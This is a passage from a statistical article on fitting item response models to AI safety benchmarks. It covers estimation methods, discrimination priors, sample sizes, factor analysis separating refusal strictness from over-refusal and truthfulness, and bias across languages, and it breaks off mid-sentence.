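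Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method. It takes little computation for one trait, but the grid grows quickly with each additional trait. It can also fail on large benchmarks. When Qu and colleagues ran mirt, a widely used R package, on their six leaderboard benchmarks, it failed to converge on the four longest, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) treats every a, b and θ as uncertain and gives each one a prior. A computer then moves randomly through possible sets of values, spending more time on sets that fit the responses and the priors well. After enough steps, the visited values approximate the full probability distribution, which gives a margin of error for every parameter. MCMC is slow, and analysts have to check that several separate runs give similar results. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about local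 cultures, found that plain maximum likelihood predicted held-out responses as well as MCMC or slightly better, with far less computation. This is probably because sampling is difficult with so many parameters.

The priors let MCMC produce estimates from very little data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted item response models to just 12 language models. As a check, it removed each one in turn, re-estimated the difficulties from the other 11, and found them stable. But we should expect stability when each refit uses 11 of the same 12 language models. The check doesn't show whether a different dozen would have given similar difficulties.

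Variational inference uses optimisation instead of random sampling. It assumes a simple form for the uncertainty, typically a separate bell curve for each parameter, and adjusts the centres and widths until together the curves are as close as possible to the true distribution. This is fast, even on large benchmarks. But separate bell curves cannot represent correlated errors, such as overestimating an item's discrimination while underestimating the distances between language models, so the margins of error tend to be too narrow.

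Spagliardi and colleagues used this method through the Python library py-irt, with its default priors and 1,000 passes through the data. In Qu and colleagues' simulations, py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other programs, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and py-irt might have done better with other settings. Still, if the fitting method produced noisy discrimination estimates, that could be one reason θ did no better than the average score on short random tests in the June study.

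*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks instead. One network produces a θ for each language model, another produces the parameters of each item, and training adjusts both until the 4PL formula reproduces the responses. The method does not require θ to follow a bell curve. It returns single values without usable margins of error, which *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tries to add with an approximate calculation. The released data cover 12 language models, so each item's four parameters must be estimated from 12 responses.

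### Why discriminations run off to infinity

Suppose six language models have θ values of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the lower three fail an item while the upper three pass it. If the item's difficulty b is 0, the 2PL gives this pattern a probability of 0.14 when the discrimination a is 1, 0.38 when a is 2, 0.84 when a is 5, and 0.99 when a is 10. The probability keeps rising with a, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate of a, and the estimate grows until the program stops. Yet an item with a true discrimination of 1 would produce this pattern 14 percent of the time.

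As language models are added, perfect splits through the middle of the group become rare, but lopsided ones don't, and safety benchmarks have many lopsided items. If 28 of 29 language models refuse a request, and the only one that complies also has the lowest θ, the split is perfect and the estimate of a again tends to infinity. If the one that complies has the highest θ, the best-fitting a is negative, and a program that requires positive values pushes it towards zero. One language model's response can therefore move an item's estimated a from one extreme to the other. The difficulty estimate, b, tends to infinity when every language model passes or every one fails. It also becomes unstable when a is close to zero, because b is then a ratio with a denominator near zero.

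A prior on *a* fixes this by penalizing very large values. In the example of the six language models, a log-normal prior with a median of 1, the py-irt default, moves the best estimate from infinity to about 1.6. If there were sixty language models, ten at each θ, and they split just as cleanly, the same prior would give an estimate of about 6. The prior therefore dominates the estimate when the data are few, but its influence shrinks as more are added.

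Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on the discriminations and a normal prior on the intercepts. To test the effect of these priors, they split the language models into two halves, fitted a 2PL to each, picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half, and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept 28 percent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68 and 76 percent with priors.

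The drop without priors is severe, and it comes from selecting items by their estimates. Of the 25 items with the highest discrimination estimates out of several hundred, some are good items and others have high estimates by chance, an advantage that does not carry over to new language models. Without priors, a short safety test built from the items with the highest estimates would consist mostly of items chosen by chance.

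The improvement is harder to interpret, because priors would raise the retained share even if they did nothing to identify better items. They pull the inflated estimates in the first half down towards those in the second. A prior strong enough to force every a to 1 would give 100 percent retention and make the estimates useless for choosing items. Checking whether the two halves rank the items in the same order would separate this effect from any real gain in identifying better items. Even with priors, between a quarter and a third of the apparent discrimination disappeared. The loss might well be larger in a new set of language models from other developers, because random halves of one set share closely related models.

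### One, two, three or four parameters?

The Rasch model avoids runaway discrimination estimates because it doesn't estimate a separate discrimination for each item. Whether safety data justify the 2PL therefore depends partly on how much the items differ in discrimination, and partly on whether there are enough language models to measure those differences.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the 1PL (Rasch), 2PL, 3PL and 4PL models on each of their eight benchmarks and got conflicting results. A likelihood-ratio test rejected the Rasch model on all eight, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁹. AIC, a score that balances fit against the number of parameters, also favoured the 2PL on all eight. BIC, a similar score with a larger penalty for parameters, favoured the Rasch model on seven.

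All three methods start from the same quantity, the gain in fit from giving each item its own a, measured as twice the increase in the log-likelihood. They differ in how large a gain they require:

- If all items really had the same discrimination, chance alone would produce a gain of about 1 per item in a large sample. The likelihood-ratio test rejects the Rasch model when the total gain is clearly above that.
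- AIC requires a gain of 2 per item.
- BIC requires ln(n) per item, where n is the number of language models. With about 170, that is 5.1.

The gains calculated from the published AIC differences mostly range from 2.6 per item on OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA to 4.5 on SORRY-Bench, above the AIC threshold of 2 but below the BIC threshold of 5.1. On Health-ORSC, a set of health-related requests, the gain is 5.7 per item, so the 2PL is also better by BIC.

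So the results are compatible. The discriminations probably differ, but 170 language models are too few for the differences to meet BIC's standard. If the differences are real, doubling the number of language models would roughly double the part of the gain that exceeds chance but raise BIC's requirement by only 0.7. On AdvBench, where the gain is now 3.9, BIC would then favour the 2PL as well.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the criterion's penalty and don't take it as real support for equal discriminations. They point out that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. This is weaker evidence of real differences than it sounds, because estimation error would spread out the fitted values even if the true ones were equal. The likelihood-ratio test is better evidence, although its tiny p-values depend on a large-sample formula and on the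 assumption that related language models are independent.

A more practical test is whether the additional parameters improve predictions of responses that were not used to fit the item response model. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) held back a fifth of the responses of 172 language models to 22 datasets, including the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. The 2PL and 3PL predicted these responses no better than the Rasch model did. The researchers suspected that there were too few language models to estimate the additional parameters well, and used the Rasch model.

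The choice between the Rasch model and the 2PL may hardly matter for ranking language models on a full benchmark. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The 2PL fit better than the Rasch model on both AIC and BIC, with a gain of about 7.3 per task, but the two sets of θ values correlated at 0.995. The choice matters more for selecting items, because item information depends on a².

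The 3PL and 4PL did badly on the safety data. The 3PL improved AIC only on HarmBench, where lenient judging may have created a floor, and BIC never favoured either model. On several benchmarks the 4PL fitted worse than the 3PL. The 3PL is just the 4PL with its ceiling set to 1, so the 4PL's best fit cannot be worse, and the fitting procedure had failed to find it.

### How many language models are enough?

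Nobody knows the true parameters of real benchmarks, so researchers have to test the estimators on simulated data. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took item parameters and distributions of θ from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three item response models, and tried to recover the values they had put in. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the neural estimator across 18,000 simulation conditions.

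The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones remained feasible, but they could give unreliable item parameters and rankings with small or non-normally distributed sets of language models. Safety work faces both problems, because its benchmarks are long, its sets of models are small, and the distributions can be skewed. On Anthropic Red Team, for example, most language models score near the ceiling.

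Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well. Spagliardi and colleagues ran 29 language models on SafetyBench and WMDP, one fewer than that. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192, but their split-half results without priors show that a cohort of up to 96 can still give badly inflated discrimination estimates.

Rankings can survive much poorer item estimates than item selection can, because the errors partly cancel over a long test. The earlier formula for the efficiency of an average score can be extended to show when weighting still helps. Let v be the true spread of the discriminations and c the typical error in estimating them, both divided by the mean discrimination. If the items are equally well matched to the language model and the errors are independent of the true values, then

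- the 2PL's weighted score captures (1 + v²) / (1 + v² + c²) of the available information, and
- the average score captures 1 / (1 + v²).

For weighting to rank more precisely than the plain average, v must exceed about 0.45 with 29 language models (c = 0.49), but only 0.19 with 192 (c = 0.19). Spagliardi and colleagues' fitted spreads all exceed both thresholds, the smallest only just, but they mix true differences with estimation error and the influence of the prior. On a benchmark calibrated with 29 language models, the plain average could therefore quite possibly rank more precisely than a 2PL, even when the items truly differ.

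No single minimum number of language models suits every benchmark, since a benchmark that nearly every model passes needs more of them than one with a 50 percent pass rate. Bulut repeats Jiang and colleagues' advice to simulate from one's own fitted model. An evaluator treats the estimated parameters as true, generates many response matrices of the same size, refits the model to each one, and checks how closely the new estimates match the original parameters. Bulut did this with 160 simulated leaderboards, each containing roughly 30 to 60 coding agents and 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, and the agents' estimated θ values correlated at 0.99 with theirs.

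These figures suggest that a few dozen test-takers may be enough to order items by difficulty. However, the simulations used a Rasch-type model, which has no discriminations to estimate, and the data followed that model exactly. A safety study that uses the 2PL to choose items would have to run simulations with unequal discriminations, and preferably with a skewed distribution of θ.

### Getting more from the same language models

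One way to cope with scarce data is to let similar questions share it. Truong and colleagues do this with "amortized calibration". A language model, Llama-3-8B, turns the text of each question into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts them into a difficulty. The EM algorithm estimates the formula's coefficients instead of a separate difficulty for every question. Across all 22 datasets, this replaces 217,268 difficulties with about 4,100 coefficients. The formula also gives a difficulty for questions that no language model has answered yet.

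The predicted difficulties fitted the responses about as well as conventionally estimated ones, on both the fitting data and held-out data, and the result held with features from a different language model. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) extends the idea to discriminations, using English practice tests for people. There, a summary of six numbers per item was enough to predict responses to entirely new items.

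Predicting the difficulty of safety prompts depends largely on whether their text reveals how language models will react. A harmful request and an over-refusal prompt may have almost the same wording but very different difficulties. Truong and colleagues also predict only difficulty, so their method does not help with the less reliable parameter. Their formula is fitted to data from the same 172 language models, so it cannot correct for anything unusual about that group.

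Another approach is to use more of the information in each response. Many language models assign a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question, and 0.95 on the correct answer is stronger evidence of ability than 0.51, although both count as a pass. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the 2PL to these probabilities instead of ones and zeros. The same fit can include pass-or-fail data from language models whose probabilities are unavailable.

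In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving the error required four times as many test-takers. Using probabilities instead of passes and fails reduced the error at every sample size. Starting from 100 test-takers with pass-or-fail data, adding 50 with probabilities gave slightly smaller errors than adding another 100 with passes and fails. However, Takayama and Shimizu assumed in these simulations that probabilities are less noisy than passes and fails and have the same expected value. When they combined real data from two leaderboards for the knowledge test MMLU, the probabilities were systematically lower than the accuracies, and the same language model tended to get a different θ from each source.

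Option probabilities helped in simulation, but *The Masked Advantage* found that right-or-wrong labels predicted held-out responses better, and attributed this to the probabilities being noisy and badly calibrated. Option probabilities could be used for multiple-choice safety tests such as SafetyBench and WMDP, but a free-text refusal has no single option whose probability can be measured, and language models that reason before answering do not provide one either.

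For free-text prompts, an evaluator could instead ask the same question several times and use the share of passes. This better estimates how often that language model refuses, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it does not add a test-taker. If one language model has an odd weakness to lock-picking requests, asking it a hundred times measures that weakness very precisely but does not show whether other models share it.

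Qu and colleagues speed up fitting by replacing the likelihood at each step with a simpler quadratic function and then updating the discriminations, the intercepts and the θ values in turn. On the six benchmarks with 2,211 language models, this was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, and in simulations it was at least about as accurate as the better methods. The method doesn't yet provide margins of error, and safety researchers rarely have enough responses for speed to be their main problem. It could still help them with split-half checks and simulations, which require fitting the same model hundreds of times.

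## Is safety one trait or several?

Every calculation so far has given a language model one θ per benchmark. In a 2PL with positive discriminations, a language model with a higher θ is more likely to pass each item than one with a lower θ. That may be nearly true of a set of similar requests, but it is much less plausible for safety as a whole. A cautious chatbot may refuse both to write malware and to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, while a permissive one may do both. The cautious chatbot then passes only the first item and the permissive one passes only the second, but the 2PL would make whichever chatbot has the higher θ more likely to pass both. An evaluator can still calculate one score for each chatbot, but that score blends two traits in proportions that nobody chose.

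### How factor analysis counts traits

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between test scores. Suppose many language models take four benchmarks. A and B correlate at 0.8, C and D also correlate at 0.8, and every other pair correlates at 0.1. If all four benchmarks measured a single trait, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, where a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the trait. The product of all four loadings would then equal the A-B correlation times the C-D correlation, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But it would also equal the A-C correlation times the B-D correlation, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One trait therefore can't produce these correlations, but two weakly correlated traits can, if A and B measure one and C and D measure the other.

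Real correlations are noisier, so analysts look at eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation between language models lies along each independent direction. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2. They add up to four, the number of benchmarks, so the first direction accounts for 50 percent of the variance and the second for 40 percent. As a rough check, analysts often divide the largest eigenvalue by the second largest, which gives 1.25 here. A high ratio suggests a single dominant trait.

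Random data also have a largest eigenvalue, which can be large when there are few language models. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating random data of the same size and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would normally produce. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that one component accounted for 48.7 percent of the variance across 18 language models. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ranks, the share fell to 40.8 percent and parallel analysis retained no factor, so they did not infer a latent safety factor.

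The same idea works at the level of single items. In a multidimensional item response model, each item has a separate discrimination for each trait:

P = σ(a·θ + d), where a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

A question about social stereotypes that mostly tests reading comprehension might have a discrimination of 0.3 on caution and 1.5 on reasoning, with d = 0. A cautious language model that reasons poorly, with θ = (2, −1), passes with probability σ(0.6 − 1.5) = 0.29, while a careless one that reasons well, with θ = (−1, 2), passes with probability σ(−0.3 + 3) = 0.94. Because the terms are added together, strength in one trait can make up for weakness in another.

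In an exploratory fit, every item may depend on every trait, and researchers estimate the discriminations from the data. Rotating the trait axes changes no prediction, so researchers can learn from the fit that one trait is too few, but not what the other traits are. In a confirmatory fit, researchers assign items to traits beforehand and test how well that grouping predicts the responses.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

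Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores on all eight benchmarks for 134 language models. They ran a factor analysis on the language models' eight θ values, one from each benchmark's own 2PL, and allowed the factors to correlate. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance between language models, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), by contrast, a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance in ten widely used capability benchmarks across 156 language models. These percentages depend on which benchmarks researchers include, since adding near-copies of a benchmark raises the leading factor's share. Even so, the difference from the safety results is large.

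Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named their three factors after the benchmarks that load on them:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which tests whether refusals survive changes in a request's style, lie at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, lies at the other. The θ values from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with those from OR-Bench-Hard.
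- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define this factor, with a correlation of 0.52.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and Health-ORSC define this factor, with a correlation of 0.58.

Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness. Although the second correlation is near zero, some individual benchmarks correlate negatively, such as AHB and TruthfulQA (−0.56).

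The names don't fit some of the benchmarks well. Do-Not-Answer tests whether a language model refuses harmful requests, which is not obviously truthfulness. AdvBench is grouped under "contextual harm", but it is a list of blunt harmful requests with little context. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the suite scored by string matching, so "contextual harm" could partly reflect which stock phrases a model uses when it refuses.

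There is evidence that scoring methods can have this effect. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks ranked them alike. Sharing a score format (multiple choice, exact match, or free text graded by a language model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept such as refusal or reasoning. Correlations between benchmarks with the same safety label were often weak, and for refusal and bias they were frequently near zero or negative. For instance, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked language models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-text tests of refusal. The 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is therefore not typical of pairs of refusal tests. Determining whether the three factors are real constructs requires evidence from outside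 the benchmarks.

It is also unclear whether there are three. The criteria that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used give different answers:

| Criterion | Number of factors favoured |
|---|---|
| CFI, which compares the fit with a model of unrelated benchmarks (target 0.95) | 3 (0.88 with two, 0.97 with three) |
| Parallel analysis, matched to the factor analysis | 3 |
| Parallel analysis, principal-components version | 2 |
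| RMSEA, a measure of absolute misfit (target below 0.06) | None (0.32 with one, and no solution reaches the target) |
| BIC, for a multidimensional fit to single items | 2 |
| Prediction of held-out language models' responses, same fit | 4, the most they tried |

Eight benchmarks give only 28 correlations, and a three-factor model has 21 free parameters to fit them. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors are based on two benchmarks each, so adding one more truthfulness test might change the factors.

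The item-level fit in the last two rows of the table checks a weak point of the main analysis, which fits each benchmark separately and so assumes that no item depends on more than one benchmark's trait. The item-level fit covers all 5,055 usable items and lets every item depend on every trait. Averaged over responses, its held-out log-likelihoods correspond to a typical probability of 66.0 percent for a new language model's actual response with one trait, 67.4 percent with two, 68.1 percent with three and 68.4 percent with four. One trait is clearly too few, and each further trait improves the predictions by less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat at least two traits as the robust conclusion and use the third to describe additional structure.

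### Refusal, over-refusal and what a composite measures

Scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard are negatively correlated, although a language model that could reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones would pass both tests. The correlation suggests that current models differ more in how readily they refuse than in how well they distinguish the two kinds of request.

Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relation in their own data. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared a Rasch model with one shared θ against a model with a separate θ for each benchmark. They scored both on held-out results using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail. Separate θs raised AUC by an average of 0.021 for pairs of refusal benchmarks, 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, and 0.062 for pairs with one of each, the largest gain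 for any pairing of concepts. This doesn't necessarily mean that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits, because a single tendency to refuse, scored in opposite directions, could produce the same gain. A Rasch model with one shared θ cannot represent benchmarks that reward opposite behaviour.

An average over several benchmarks is harder to reproduce from a few items when the benchmarks tend to rank models in opposite orders. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built several composite scores, each an average over some of their benchmarks, and tested how well 25 items could reproduce the composite's ranking of held-out language models. For the composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing its harmless requests counted in a model's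 favour.

The arithmetic behind this improvement is simple. The average of k standardised scores has variance

[1 + (k − 1)ρ̄] / k,

where ρ̄ is the mean correlation between pairs. For these three benchmarks, ρ̄ is (0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) / 3 = −0.18, which gives a variance of 0.21. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard changes the sign of two correlations, raises ρ̄ to 0.78 and quadruples the variance to 0.85. The error from using a short test stays about the same, so it blurs the ranking much less. If the error is just large enough to give a correlation of 0.79 before the reversal, this calculation predicts about 0.93 afterwards, not far from the 0.96 they observed.

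Reversing OR-Bench-Hard also raised the recovery of the ranking on the composite of all eight benchmarks, from 0.65 to 0.82 with 25 random items. This was a larger gain than any tested item-selection algorithm achieved over random selection. Across seven composites, the mean correlation between the components closely predicted how easy the composite was to recover (a rank correlation of 0.93).

But the reversed composite measures something else. Three invented language models show the difference:

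| | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Plain average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Tells requests apart | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Answers everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The reversed average measures strictness well, but it gives a perfect score to a model that refuses every request. Few people would call that model the safest of the three in any useful sense, or want to deploy it. The plain average ranks the discerning model first, but it ranks refusing everything above answering everything only because two of the three benchmarks test refusal.

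Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe composites with opposed components as incoherent and warn against estimating them efficiently before checking their direction. The warning is useful, but "incoherent" seems too strong. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. A composite of refusal and over-refusal can be justified in the same way if both matter. Language models differ less on this composite, so it is harder to estimate and needs a longer test.

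A one-trait item response model can reverse the scoring of over-refusal items without the evaluator choosing to. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to all the items, HarmBench loaded on it at +0.92, SORRY-Bench at +0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, at −0.64. The 2PL ranks language models by Σax, so passing an item with a negative discrimination a lowers θ, and answering a harmless question counts against safety. An average would keep the direction that the evaluator chose. A prior that allows only positive discriminations would push many of these items towards a = 0, so they would hardly count. An evaluator who pools refusal and over-refusal prompts in a one-trait 2PL therefore gets a strictness score, even if it is labelled safety.

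### When one trait dominates

Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is primarily one-dimensional. In a factor analysis of pass/fail results from 61 configurations on MultiJail, the largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above their cutoff of 3 for using a single trait. On XSafety, another multilingual set of safety prompts, the ratio was 3.31 across 53 configurations, which they call borderline. They also report high KMO statistics (0.942 and 0.897), but KMO measures whether items share enough correlation to justify factor analysis, so a test that measures two strong traits could also score high.

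Much of the disagreement with the three-factor result probably comes from the prompts. MultiJail covers 18 categories of harm, from theft to self-harm, but it rewards refusal throughout and does not test truthfulness or over-refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also span many kinds of harm, and their scores correlate at 0.89. In both studies, a general readiness to refuse such requests explains most of the differences between language models.

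Adding over-refusal prompts to MultiJail might not change its eigenvalue ratio much. Reversing a benchmark's scoring flips the sign of all its correlations with other benchmarks but leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Negatively correlated benchmarks can therefore still share one dominant direction, and one such direction accounts for about 85 percent of the variance among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The over-refusal prompts would mostly fall on the same direction as the existing prompts, with negative discriminations. Truthfulness prompts would be more likely to bring out a second factor. MultiJail may already contain some over-refusal prompts by accident. Native speakers noticed a seemingly benign one about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card, and GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless. Refusing these prompts counts as a pass, so stricter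 models score higher on them, as they do on the rest.

The choice of language models also matters. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models in five families. Grok configurations gave unsafe responses at rates of up to 28.1 percent, while no Claude configuration exceeded 4.4 percent. If one group does worse on nearly every prompt, nearly all prompts correlate positively, and the leading eigenvalue grows even if subtler traits distinguish the language models within each group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew on many more developers, which made other traits more likely to be detected.

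Zhang and colleagues looked for traits specific to a category of harm. After accounting for θ, the leftover correlation between prompts averaged 0.027 within a category and 0.004 between categories. The difference is statistically clear but very small, which supports a single trait. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language model finds the same categories hardest and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.465. They cite this as evidence that the models were not refusing everything uniformly. But under a Rasch model, the order of difficulty should be the same for every language model apart from noise, so a moderate W is compatible with some category-specific weaknesses. Noise may account for part of the disagreement, since pass rates in the categories all lie between 0.87 and 0.98.

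Even a benchmark made up only of requests that language models should refuse can measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed HELM Safety leaderboard results for 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A confirmatory model with a separate trait for each type predicted held-out responses better than any one-trait model. The typical probability it assigned to the observed response was 77 percent, compared with 72 percent for the best one-trait model, a 3PL. Giving each of HarmBench's seven harm categories its own trait hardly improved on this.

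The copyright items account for most of the difference. The copyright trait correlates at only 0.45 with the trait for direct requests and 0.60 with the trait for contextual requests, while those two correlate at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a language model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training and much less on its tendency to refuse. Without the copyright items, adding a second trait raised the typical probability only from 74.6 to 75.7 percent, although the improvement appeared in all five data splits.

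Ignoring a second trait can also make items look biased towards a company. Among language models matched on a single HarmBench score, those from OpenAI and Anthropic differed significantly on 13 of the 398 items. When Stewart and colleagues matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one item still showed a difference. The companies may just have different strengths across the three types of request, which can look like unfairness in particular items when models are matched on a single score. However, the test has limited power with only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and the separate scores may hide real differences between the companies because they are calculated from the same items being tested.

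### Separating safety from reasoning

None of these analyses of safety benchmarks includes a trait for general capability. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, adds one by including capability benchmarks. It fits a multidimensional item response model to the responses of 100 open-weight language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. The fit was exploratory, so it did not use the benchmarks' labels. Two dominant traits emerged each time Ai2 repeated the analysis, and Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety based on their correlations with the benchmark scores.

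Some of those correlations follow. The direction of a latent trait is arbitrary, and the published signs are reversed here so that higher values of the safety trait go with higher scores on the jailbreak benchmarks.

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
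| XSTest (over-refusal and harmful prompts) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Most of the jailbreak benchmarks measure what their names suggest, but BBQ, a bias benchmark, seems to measure mainly reasoning. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A language model may answer "John" because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and across these 100 models the differences in score follow reasoning. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion with different language models. They found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, and they add that BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new commercial models. WMDP gives higher scores to models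 that know less about hazardous subjects, so stronger reasoners score worse on it. Averaging WMDP with BBQ would therefore partly cancel the reasoning trait, and the result would contain little information about safety.

WildJailbreak measures a mix of traits. Its 2,000 harmful prompts align with safety, while its 250 harmless ones, which test over-refusal, align more with general reasoning. The harmless prompts are so few that the average still looks like a pure safety score. XSTest has roughly equal numbers of both kinds and correlates about equally with safety and general reasoning. Ai2 found that HarmBench's copyright items align much less with safety than its other items do, which agrees with the analysis by Stewart and colleagues.

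The result for harmless prompts is harder to reconcile with OR-Bench-Hard, which lies at the opposite end of a single axis from refusal. Desai and colleagues tested whether OR-Bench belonged with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension rather than over-refusal, and over-refusal fitted far better than any of the three. Perhaps WildJailbreak's harmless prompts take more skill to recognise as harmless, while passing OR-Bench-Hard mostly takes a willingness to answer. The difference may also arise because the suite has six reasoning benchmarks and relatively few harmless prompts, so a fit dominated by two traits has no separate trait for over-refusal. Ai2 itself notes that a different mix of benchmarks could bring out different traits.

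BenchMIRT predicted 79 percent of held-out responses correctly, compared with 70 percent for a method that assumed a language model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. This is limited evidence for two traits because the simpler method ignores the difficulty of individual questions, so a one-trait item response model would presumably also beat it. Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking language models on randomly held-out items.

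### Ranking language models on more than one trait

The most direct way to report several traits is a profile, with separate scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, truthfulness and any other trait the tests distinguish. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend this wherever benchmarks measure separate traits. Without further argument, one language model ranks above another only if it scores at least as well on every trait and better on one. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way, and a profile reports that accurately, though it makes a leaderboard harder to construct.

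Ranking models by their safety profiles requires a weight for each trait. Suppose model F refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 60 percent of harmless ones that look harmful, while model G refuses 85 percent and answers 90 percent. F ranks higher only if refusing harmful requests gets more than three quarters of the weight. An item response model cannot determine whether it should get that much, because discrimination parameters do not measure how much a failure matters.

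If a service receives a thousand harmless but suspicious-looking requests for every harmful one, choosing F over G means about 3,000 extra needless refusals for each harmful answer avoided. That is a poor trade-off if the harmful answers are insulting jokes, but it may be a very good one if they are instructions for growing a pathogen. Developers of a children's homework helper and of a tool for security researchers could reasonably weight the same two scores differently.

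Evaluators who don't want strength in one trait to make up for weakness in another can set a minimum for refusing the most serious requests, then rank only the language models that meet it by how rarely they over-refuse. Like a set of weights, this minimum is a value judgement that evaluators need to justify publicly. If they publish each model's score on every trait alongside the ranking, readers who disagree with the judgement can apply their own.

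## How can the effects of language, judge and sampling be separated from a model's safety?

Scoring each trait separately still attributes every pass and fail to the language model alone. But a chatbot may refuse a request in English and comply in Swahili, or comply only on the second try, and a harsh judge may fail a response that a mild one would pass. These nuisance effects shift responses only in some conditions, such as one bad translation, whereas an item's difficulty belongs to the request and stays the same across conditions.

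If every language model is tested under the same conditions and a nuisance effect changes all their scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. The ranking becomes less reliable when conditions differ between models, or when the effect is larger for some models than for others. An average score cannot distinguish these causes, but an item response model sometimes can by giving each its own term.

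### Differential item functioning

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers with equal θ but from different groups have different chances of passing it, so a lower pass rate in one group is not enough to show DIF. Analysts can look for DIF by sorting test-takers into bands by total score and comparing the two groups' odds of passing the item within each band. They can also use Lord's chi-squared, which estimates the item's difficulty and discrimination separately in each group and checks whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

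In uniform DIF, only an item's difficulty changes between languages. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 in both languages, but a difficulty of 0 in English and 1 in Thai. A language model with θ = 1 passes it with probability 0.73 in English and 0.50 in Thai, and every other model also does worse in Thai. In non-uniform DIF, the discrimination also changes, so the Thai version might be harder for strict models and easier for lax ones.

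Both methods need a fair measure of θ to test whether an item is fair, but that measure comes from items that may be unfair. Every method in this section needs an assumption to avoid this circularity.

### A model with terms for language

In their multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues set the probability of a safe response at

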